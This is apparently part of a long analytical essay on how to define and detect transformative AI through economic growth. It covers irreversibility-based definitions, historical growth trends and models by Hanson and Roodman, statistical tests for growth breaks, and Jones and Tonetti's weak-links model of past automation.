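Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose a scheme that doesn't use a growth rate. They treat "practically irreversible" change as the core of any transformation, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They sort this change into three levels by how many areas of life it affects and how extreme it is.

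| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison | Possible AI cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, autonomous weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible, in most important areas of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language interfaces, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and wellbeing | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

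Several of the hard cases fit this scheme easily. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers deal with one another, regardless of their effect on output. An AI takeover would be radically transformative even if growth were 3%. Electricity, which falls short of Open Philanthropy's standard, has a level of its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still use productivity as evidence, treating a pervasive rise in it as a key indicator of the middle level.

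This scheme is vaguer than a growth threshold. People can rarely tell whether a change is irreversible while it is happening. In 1810, for example, they could not tell whether industrialisation was locked in. The scheme sets no number for "extreme" and doesn't specify how important a narrow change must be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard as a technology that is now very hard to replace, though few people would call it transformative. They also describe each level by an AI system's potential, so, as with Cotra's condition, somebody has to judge what the system could do.

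Kokotajlo prefers a definition that captures what matters, even if it takes work to make precise, to a precise one that misses what matters. That seems right for deciding what to prepare for, since ordinary growth is weak evidence that no transition has begun. But a growth threshold is much better for settling a disagreement afterwards. MacAskill and Moll could write down terms that anyone can check against public statistics, and it is hard to imagine them doing the same for irreversibility.

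Growth estimates can change long after the event, but such revisions matter less when the threshold is high. In 1981 the standard estimate of British TFP growth for 1801–1830 was 1.3% a year, and Crafts now puts it at 0.19%. That revision of about one percentage point turned an apparent surge into near-stagnation, but one of the same size would make no difference to whether an economy had grown by 30%.

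## Which historical trend to compare with

Whether growth is within historical trends depends on the trend chosen, and people who argue about AI use three. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, US labour productivity has alternated between periods of slow and fast growth since 1947, and growth in world output has sped up over thousands of years. Growth of 5% a year would be a sharp break from both US trends, but it is slower than one model of world output implies for 2026.

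### Steady US growth since 1870

Economists often extrapolate from US income per person because the United States has been among the technological leaders for most of the period, so little of its growth came from copying richer countries. Davidson calls the Great Depression the only real exception to the constant rate, though growth has been less steady in England and western Europe. The average also depends slightly on the start date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives 1.7% a year since 1820.

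Total output has grown less steadily. By Roodman's figures, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grows by 2% a year, total output grows by about 5% a year with the population growth of the 1820s and by under 3% with that of the 2010s. Total growth of 5% would have been nearly normal for the early United States, but it would be a large break from the trend now.

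A constant percentage may also be the wrong baseline. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) tends to rise by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. If that is the normal pattern, steady 2% growth is an acceleration, and AI could be causing one without the growth rate rising. The argument is stronger for TFP than for income per person, which grew faster after 1929 than before.

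### Fast and slow periods since 1947

US output per hour has been much less steady. In the table, the rates up to 1995 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. The next two are averages of the yearly changes in the bureau's *Labor productivity growth*, plus its figure for 2019. The most recent comes from the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). All the rates cover businesses outside farming.

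| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 1973–1995 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 2005–2019 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |

The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so recent growth is ordinary by this standard. AI could add 1.5 percentage points to the 2005–2019 rate for a decade, and growth would still be within its postwar range.

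TFP growth has varied as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* puts it at 2.0% a year in 1960–1973 and zero in 1973–1981. Even the faster rate is below 2.7%, the lower end of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's range for transformative AI at recent US rates.

The growth rates in the table depend on where each period starts and ends. Sprague (2021), in *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, dates the latest slowdown from 2005, and the bureau's figures for 1997–2005 show growth of 3.3% a year, slightly faster than in any period in the table. The bureau also revises its past figures. In a table that ends in 2008, it gave 2.5% a year for 1995–2000, but its later yearly figures for the same period average 2.8%.

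### Hanson's growth modes

Over thousands of years, changes in growth have been far larger. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output since two million BCE as a few long eras, or "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. He used DeLong's estimates of world output, replacing the oldest figures with newer population estimates.

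Hanson first fitted the data with a sum of exponential curves. In such a sum, a fast-growing mode can remain a tiny part of the economy for a long time before it outgrows the rest. Four curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. One of them, which doubled every 58 years, had no clear historical meaning and seemed only to smooth the transition to industry.

Hanson's preferred version uses three curves. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where a sets how sharply one gives way to the other. The formula is a simple sum when a is 1. The transition is abrupt when a is large and very slow when a is close to zero. He estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

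| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | About 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson calculates that if another growth mode arrives with a jump of similar size, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. A later abstract by Hanson shortens this to days. The timing of the transition is even less certain. If output grows by a similar factor in each mode, the next transition would come in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth after a mode becomes dominant gives 2067 or 2075.

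Two transitions are very little evidence for the size of a third. Hanson did test his method by fitting both versions to data up to 1900 and forecasting the 20th century. The sum of four curves predicted 35-fold growth in world output, close to the 37-fold rise in his data, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

The preferred version has since erred badly in the other direction, by predicting too much growth. Its formula makes total growth a weighted average of the modes' growth rates, with equal weights when the new mode catches up with the old. For 2020 this gives growth of 5 to 6% a year, but the world economy has been growing at about 3%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because DeLong added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for new and better goods. However, that adjustment adds only 0.7 percentage points a year.

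### Roodman's accelerating economy

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled the acceleration as one continuous process in which a bigger economy grows faster. Leaving out technical details, his equation is:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shocks

Here Y is world output, s sets how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ is a constant for wear and loss. If B were zero, growth would be constant apart from the shocks. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, so each doubling of world output raises the main term by 46%.

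In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) explains the mechanism with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If it invests enough to double all four, the added labour, capital and skills double output, and the added technology doubles it again, to 4. It can then invest four times as much, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36. Technology is essential here because any number of workers can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine.

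If growth keeps rising with size in this way, output becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, plus or minus 16 years, and almost no chance that output stays finite forever.

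Roodman treats the infinity as evidence that the model omits something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources, rather than as a literal prediction. When he added to the model a resource that growth depletes, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

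The early data are an obvious weakness. Roodman's population figures rely heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." He uses error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Scaling the series down or up by roughly these margins moved the median date only to 2050 or 2043. But shifting every figure in the same direction cannot reveal mistakes about when growth sped up or slowed down. Before 1500, Roodman filled gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling in the 14th century, although historians think the Black Death raised average incomes in Europe.

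The slowdown since the 1960s is a more serious problem. For each date, Roodman refitted the model using only earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, which suggests that 19th-century growth broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1960, output has been lower than the model predicts. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, the equation implies a growth rate of about 1 / (B × years left until predicted output becomes infinite). That gives 6–7% for 2019 and roughly 9% for 2026, two to three times the actual rate. Davidson attributes the end of the acceleration to falling birth rates after about 1880, when getting richer no longer led societies to have more children.

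### What 5% growth would mean

Suppose that US income per person, US output per hour and world output all grew by 5% a year for a decade.

| Record | Growth it implies now | Growth of 5% would be |
|---|---|---|
| US income per person since 1870 | About 2% | Two and a half times the trend |
| US output per hour since 1947 | 1.4–3.1% | Faster than any period in the record |
| World output, Hanson's preferred model | 5–6% | Close to the trend |
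| World output, Roodman's model | About 9% | Well below the trend |

Davidson gives more weight to the recent trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the long record for forecasts many decades ahead. That seems reasonable for forecasting, but the long record is nearly useless as a baseline for detecting an effect of AI. World growth could almost triple from its present rate without exceeding Roodman's curve. The long record is more useful for judging whether growth far above 3% is possible. Growth has risen more than tenfold since antiquity, so a century and a half of steady US growth doesn't rule out another rise.

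### How long a break takes to show

Even with an agreed baseline, a small change in growth is hard to detect because growth varies so much from year to year. In the bureau's yearly productivity figures for 1994–2018, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about 1.25 percentage points. The calculation below uses a slightly more cautious figure of 1.5 points.

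An average over several years varies less, because good and bad years partly cancel out. If the years are independent, the standard error of an n-year average is 1.5/√n. By a common convention, a rise stands out when it is at least two standard errors. A rise of d points therefore needs:

n = (2 × 1.5 / d)² = (3 / d)² years

| Growth rises from 2% to | Years needed to stand out |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 36 |
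| 3% | 9 |
| 4% | 3 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 20% | 1 |

The required time is the same in the last two rows, but the evidence is not equally convincing. A year of 5% growth is two standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance about once in 40 years. A year of 20% growth is twelve standard deviations above the average, so chance is not a serious explanation.

Nine years is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to detect a one-point rise in growth. After nine years, a real one-point rise has only an even chance of passing the two-standard-error test, because random variation is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it. Reaching an 80% chance takes about 18 years. The formula also assumes that the old growth rate is known exactly. If that rate is estimated from only the 15 years from 2005 to 2019, the nine years become about 23. Fast years also tend to cluster, which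 makes the average less reliable. For example, productivity grew by at least 2.7% in every year from 1998 to 2004.

By the same method, the 2.3% growth since late 2019 is only about one standard error above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. Growth in a single quarter is even weaker evidence of a change in trend. Quartz (2026) reported annualised productivity growth of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter the rate was 4.9%. The bureau had first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.6%. Its estimate for the year to that quarter also rose, from 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) to 2.4%.

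### False alarms

Growth can also jump for reasons unrelated to new technology. The largest US example is mobilisation for the Second World War. By official figures, real GDP grew by 17 to 19% in each year from 1941 to 1943, as the government bought weapons on a huge scale and unemployed people took jobs. GDP per person rose by more than 15% a year, enough to meet the terms of the wager between MacAskill and Moll. In 1946, after the war orders stopped, real GDP fell by about 12%.

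Rebounds from recessions can look similar. Real GDP grew by about 13% in 1936, but that only brought it back to roughly its 1929 level. Productivity can also rise during a slump if firms cut hours faster than output. US output per hour grew by 3.6% in 2009 and 3.4% in 2010, then did not grow in 2011.

The pandemic produced both kinds of distortion. US GDP grew at an annualised rate of over 30% in the third quarter of 2020, just after lockdowns caused a record fall. An index from the Economic Policy Institute shows output per hour rising 5.2% in 2020, when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. It rose another 1.7% in 2021 and fell 1.9% in 2022. Growth over the three years averaged 1.6% a year, close to the rate before the pandemic.

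Catch-up growth lasts much longer. China's official GDP grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely because the country adopted technology and methods that richer countries already had. If a country that produces a fifth of world output grows by 10% a year, it adds two percentage points to world growth, even without any advance at the technological frontier. Such growth slows as the gap closes, as it did in Japan. A test for the effects of a new technology should therefore include growth in leading economies as well as the world total.

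### A usable test

To be usable, a test needs a baseline, period and margin chosen before anyone sees the results. For the United States, a reasonable test is whether nonfarm output per hour grows by an average of more than 3.2% a year over ten years, starting at a business-cycle peak. If it does, growth has left its historical range.

The baseline is the 2.2% average since 1947, and the margin is one percentage point, so the threshold is 3.2%. The test covers ten years, which is about the length the calculation above gives when the baseline comes from the whole postwar period. It starts at a business-cycle peak so that a recovery doesn't count as a break. Productivity growth would have passed an eight-year test in 1997–2005, when it averaged 3.3% a year, but it would have failed a ten-year test because it averaged only 3.0% over the decade to 2005.

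If growth reached 20 or 30%, waiting ten years would be pointless. One year in which GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak is enough, unless the country is mobilising for war.

The last business cycle peaked in late 2019, so the current ten-year period ends in late 2029. US output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year so far, and would have to grow by about 5% a year from the third quarter of 2026 to pass.

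## Why past automation left US growth at about 2% a year

Since 1870 the United States has adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, yet income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. AI could be as important as any of these technologies and still leave growth within its historical range. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, bases an argument about AI on this observation, and he and his colleague Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation.

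### Jones's "business as usual" argument

In slides from February 2026, Jones contrasts a future in which AI greatly speeds up growth with one in which it is "business as usual". Together with his talks and essays, they give this argument for the second:

- AI is the latest stage of automation, which has been going on for about 200 years, from textile looms and steam engines to computers.
- Earlier stages transformed the economy. Thomas Edison was only starting his experiments with electric lighting in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had changed both factories and city life.
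- US income per person nevertheless kept growing at about 2% a year.
- Any one technology runs into diminishing returns, and new ideas get harder to find. Growth might therefore have slowed if inventors had stopped at steam or electricity.
- AI may be the next big idea, and may keep growth at 2% for another fifty years.

US growth has been steady over the long run, but it has varied over shorter periods. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, credits earlier general-purpose technologies with productivity booms. A decade-long boom barely shows in a 150-year trend line, so AI could add a percentage point to annual growth for a decade without changing the line much.

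Steady growth alone doesn't support the claim about diminishing returns, because growth would also have been steady if the great inventions had made little difference to it. Jones (2025) argues for diminishing returns by writing economic growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. Spending on research has kept rising while growth has stayed at about 2%, so each unit of research must now yield less growth than it used to. He calls this the Red Queen theory, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

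*AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, gives a theory that makes it less surprising that inventions arrived just fast enough to keep growth at 2%. In this theory, living standards depend on the total number of ideas people have ever had, since any number of people can use an idea at once. The long-run growth rate of income per person therefore depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas grows, and if that number rises steadily, so does income. The theory also gives a reason to expect slower growth from now on, because population growth is falling.

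Jones told the same audience that he expects AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years, and he called continued 2% growth the worst case.

### What this means for the baseline

If Jones's argument is right, US growth without AI may be below 2% a year, and AI could be adding a lot to growth even if the total stays near 2%.

Suppose that growth in income per person would fall to 1.2% a year without AI, and that AI adds 0.8 percentage points. Growth would then stay on its old trend of 2% a year. After 25 years, people would be 22% richer than they would have been without AI, but a test of whether growth has left its historical range couldn't detect that contribution.

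A lower baseline is plausible, since US output per hour grew by only 1.4% a year between 2005 and 2019. But nobody can observe the baseline, and anyone who assumes a low enough one can credit AI with any growth rate. The argument requires an independent estimate of growth without new technology. Jones and Tonetti provide one for the past, and their estimate depends on a theory of why even spectacular technologies have limited effects.

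### Weak links

Jones notes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Tasks like this are weak links. They are essential but improve slowly, so they limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

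The idea comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. Its name, the O-ring theory, refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, 2026). In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked whether economists could reconcile the arrival of AI with steady past growth, and bottlenecks of this kind were a large part of their answer.

The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive what happens when some tasks become unlimited. Sort all tasks into those that AI takes over, with output Y₁, and the rest, with output Y₂. Total output Y is then given by:

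Y^(−ρ) = a₁ × Y₁^(−ρ) + a₂ × Y₂^(−ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a₁ and a₂ reflect how important each group is. Because σ is below one, ρ is positive, so a larger Y₁ makes the first term smaller. In competitive markets, each group's share of income equals its term divided by the total. If the first group earns a share s, the second term is 1 − s of the total.

Now let Y₁ become infinite and leave Y₂ unchanged. The first term disappears, and only the second is left:

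new Y^(−ρ) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−ρ)

Raising both sides to the power −1/ρ gives the result:

new Y / old Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ = ½, the exponent is −1, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The table gives the gain for other values.

| Elasticity σ | Tasks earning 2% of income | Tasks earning a third | Tasks earning half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
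| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

### Unlimited software and unlimited thought

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI made it free and unlimited, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of ½. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1%. Their 2% figure for software is roughly the GDP share of the publishing industry, which includes software firms, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks, retailers and other businesses. Including them might double software's share, but the gain would still be only a few percent.

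Jones's best-known figure of this kind is that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%. Two sets of assumptions lead to it. In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti assume that labour earns two thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, so s is a third. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 19%, although the draft gives 18%. Conversable Economist instead describes the 19% in Jones's published essay as the effect of replacing half of all economic inputs. When s is a half, the formula gives 19% only if σ is 0.2.

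The estimated gain is very sensitive to σ. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of ½ and got a gain of 50% from the same third of income. Spread over a decade, this one-time increase in the level of output would add about four percentage points a year to growth.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the replaced accountants and programmers never worked again. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the same production function, with s at a third and σ at 0.3, would give a gain of 48% instead of 19%. If investment also raised the capital stock in proportion to output, output would end up about 2.7 times as large. Spread over 20 years, a 19% gain adds 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, while growing to 2.7 times the original size adds about five.

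Those assumptions are generous, because many accountants would not be good electricians. But the 19% is closer to the immediate gain than to the eventual one. It also leaves out any effect on research, where unlimited thought might matter most. Jones and Tonetti treat the calculation as a preliminary step toward a fuller model that simulates future growth and allows both workers and capital to adjust.

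### Evidence on the elasticity

Economists have measured the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour many times, and nearly always find a value below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review that puts it at 0.3 on average, and two recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These are upper limits for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks in their model, because firms can also give machines new tasks when machines get cheaper. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

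Their other evidence is computers' share of income. If σ is below one, a task's share of income falls as the task becomes abundant. Computers' share of US private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though businesses now have far more computing power.

This supports a σ below one but gives little indication of how far below. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, doubling the amount of computing relative to total output would cut computing's income share by about 80%. Computing has doubled many times since 2000, and its share has fallen by less than a third. That could be because firms kept finding new tasks for computers, as the model allows, or because σ is much closer to one.

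### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti apply this framework to US history. They divide production into a fixed set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or for other reasons that affect all tasks equally, such as higher quality.

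The model has a surprising implication, which is that the act of automating a task adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). If machines improve gradually, firms switch at the moment when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves as fast as machines do. Jones and Tonetti's central equation is:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

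Baseline growth is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, plus the contribution from other sources of growth. Machines' faster improvement adds to this baseline only on automated tasks, and the capital share measures how important those tasks are.

National statistics supply TFP growth and the capital share but not how fast people or machines improve at individual tasks. To work that out, Jones and Tonetti first calculate how fast labour became more effective overall, which was 2.3% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Part of this came from automation, because as machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer of them. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the concentration adds at least x/(1 − σ) to the effectiveness of labour. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 points:

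baseline ≤ 2.3 − 2.4 = −0.1% a year

TFP grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 0.35, so machines' productivity grew faster than people's by at least (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or about 3.7 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti's unrounded figures give 3.6.

The "at least" depends on the assumption that the tasks firms automate use no less labour than the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are easy for machines. Multiplying large numbers takes people a long time, so it was expensive to do by hand and an early candidate for automation.

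A baseline near zero implies that people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do. This is plausible because the official figures already count education separately. Jones and Tonetti argue that today's graduates are probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer than graduates were in 1950. People could still have improved if something else, such as capital going to the wrong firms, held productivity back, because the baseline combines both effects.

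The model also explains why conventional accounting implies that capital in private business became 1% less effective each year, even though machines clearly did not get worse. In the model, firms spread their capital over more and more tasks, which leaves less of it for each one.

### Dating automation with ChatGPT

No official series records what fraction of tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using OpenAI's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector that people could do and that already existed at the start of the period. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

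For private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This corresponds to automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The rest of the data come from official productivity accounts. The table uses σ = 0.3, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped |
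|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

### If automation had stopped in 1950

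The last column comes from a thought experiment. Jones and Tonetti freeze the set of automated tasks in the first year of each period but let machines and people keep improving at their historical rates. A loom that existed in 1950 can become far faster, but no firm can hand a machine a task that people did in 1950. (Frozen AI is a different case, in which the systems stop improving while their use keeps spreading.)

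Under these conditions, the automated tasks become so cheap that by 2023 capital earns almost none of the income of private business, instead of the actual 42%. Machines' 3.6-point lead then adds almost nothing to growth, which falls towards the baseline of roughly zero. Averaged over the whole period, TFP growth falls from 1.2% a year to less than 0.2%, which is the 87% loss. TFP in 2023 would be about 1.1 times its 1950 level, instead of 2.4 times.

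The loss is much smaller in most other sectors partly because the freeze starts in 1987, which leaves less time for growth to fall behind. In agriculture the freeze also starts in 1950, but capital earns a larger share of income there and machines' lead is slightly smaller.

These figures support Jones's suggestion that growth would have slowed without new inventions. They don't show what any single invention contributed, because the freeze stops electrical, mechanical and computer automation all at once. The freeze also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the old machines at the same pace, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted if firms could not automate anything new.

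How much of past growth came from automation therefore depends on what counts as automation. The switch from people to machines itself contributed nothing, but without the switches since 1950 most of the growth would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new firms contribute to growth. Apple added very little in its first year but has added a lot since. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February 2026, reports their answer for automation as "around half".

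### How much depends on ChatGPT's estimates

Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on the automation rate. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, machines' minimum lead over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The baseline could then account for nearly all of past TFP growth, and stopping automation in 1950 might have made very little difference.

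An error of that size is quite possible. Starting from 33% in 1950, the automated share would have reached 64% in 2023 at half the rate, instead of 81%. Historians could easily disagree by that much about the fraction of "management of the factory" that machines now perform. The published ChatGPT instructions for motor vehicles even include a line about considering what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture version.

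In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary but not whether they all share a bias. Published histories probably cover new machines more fully than the manual work that continued beside them, so an AI system that relies on those histories may overstate automation every time.

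The choice of σ matters too, though less. With σ at 0.1, the share of TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 falls from 87% to 57%. With σ at ½, it rises to 134%, meaning TFP would have declined. Surprisingly, past growth appears to depend more on automation when tasks replace one another more easily. This is because a higher σ attributes more of labour's rising effectiveness to automation and less to the baseline.

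### A fixed list of tasks

Another objection is that the list contains only tasks that already existed at the start. Nobody entered data into a spreadsheet or repaired a personal computer in 1950, and people do much of the work that has appeared since. If the list included new tasks as they arose, the automated share would rise more slowly, and the main result no longer holds if the share rises half as fast.

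Jones and Tonetti reply that most new work is a new way of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Similarly, the spreadsheet is a new method of bookkeeping. They also point out that in a weak-links model, adding another essential task can reduce output, because that task can also hold production back. They tried a version in which inventors create new goods that need new tasks, but it complicated the model and gave many of the same predictions.

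The reply works well for agriculture, where the product has changed little, but less well for the whole economy, which now produces things that are hard to match to any task from 1950.

### Whether AI will meet the same weak links

Critics who expect much faster growth mostly accept the history but doubt that it applies to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the study a reasonable way to quantify past automation but notes that its building blocks would have been familiar ten years ago. Coey argues that companies will direct research at the bottlenecks because that is where they can earn the most. AI systems may also act as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour. People and AI may also share a task, so that better software makes the person more productive at the bottleneck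 itself. Jones and Tonetti's model excludes this last possibility because it assumes that machines can only replace people within a task.

The argument about directed research is weaker than it looks, because companies have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's estimates already include whatever progress resulted. The argument about digital workers is stronger, because one general-purpose system might take over many tasks at once, which no earlier machine did.

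Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar case. The data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI, with the help of capable robots, will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

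That is partly right. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth can explode once machines perform every task, even if σ is low. But Bayesian Investor also expects energy and similar limits to replace labour as the constraint. If energy is essential and hard to expand, output still depends on how easily other inputs can substitute for it. Growth would then be tied to how fast the energy supply grows instead of how fast people improve.

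Most of the disagreement is therefore about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks. By ChatGPT's estimate, people still perform 19% of the tasks on the private business list. If that share kept falling at its historical rate of 1.7% a year, it would take almost 80 years to reach 5%. If it fell by 10% a year, more than twice the rate in the computer industry, it would take about 13 years.

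## What AI has added to growth so far

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Spending on the data centres, chips and software used to build it counts towards GDP straight away, and firms that use it may produce more per hour. Published estimates of how much the spending has added to US growth range from a few tenths of a percentage point to 1.3 points a year. The evidence that using AI has raised national productivity is much weaker.

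US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. The bureau had first estimated the annual rate at 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending as well as to the AI buildout and software.

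### How spending on AI enters GDP

When a technology company opens a data centre, statisticians record the building as investment in structures, the servers as investment in equipment, and the software as investment in intellectual property. They don't count the chips separately, because the value of the servers already includes them. They also exclude land, because buying it only transfers an existing asset.

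Investment includes goods made abroad, but GDP measures only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, $80 million of it on foreign chips and assembly and $20 million on American work. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $80 million, and GDP rises by $20 million. The subtraction only removes foreign production already counted in investment, so it doesn't mean that imports hurt growth.

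This matters a lot for AI because much of the hardware comes from Asia. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the third quarter, and that imports of chips and similar goods surged. In the revised data, US household and business spending on consumption and fixed investment grew at a 5.8% rate, well above the 4.3% growth in output. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese newswire report, says that trade as a whole reduced growth by 3.2 percentage points, with imports accounting for 2.6 of those points. Those imports include many goods unrelated to AI.

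Errors in the import figures therefore directly affect measured growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised the estimate of first-quarter growth by half a percentage point, to 2.1%, mainly because imports were lower than the bureau had thought.

### Why the 2026 estimates differ

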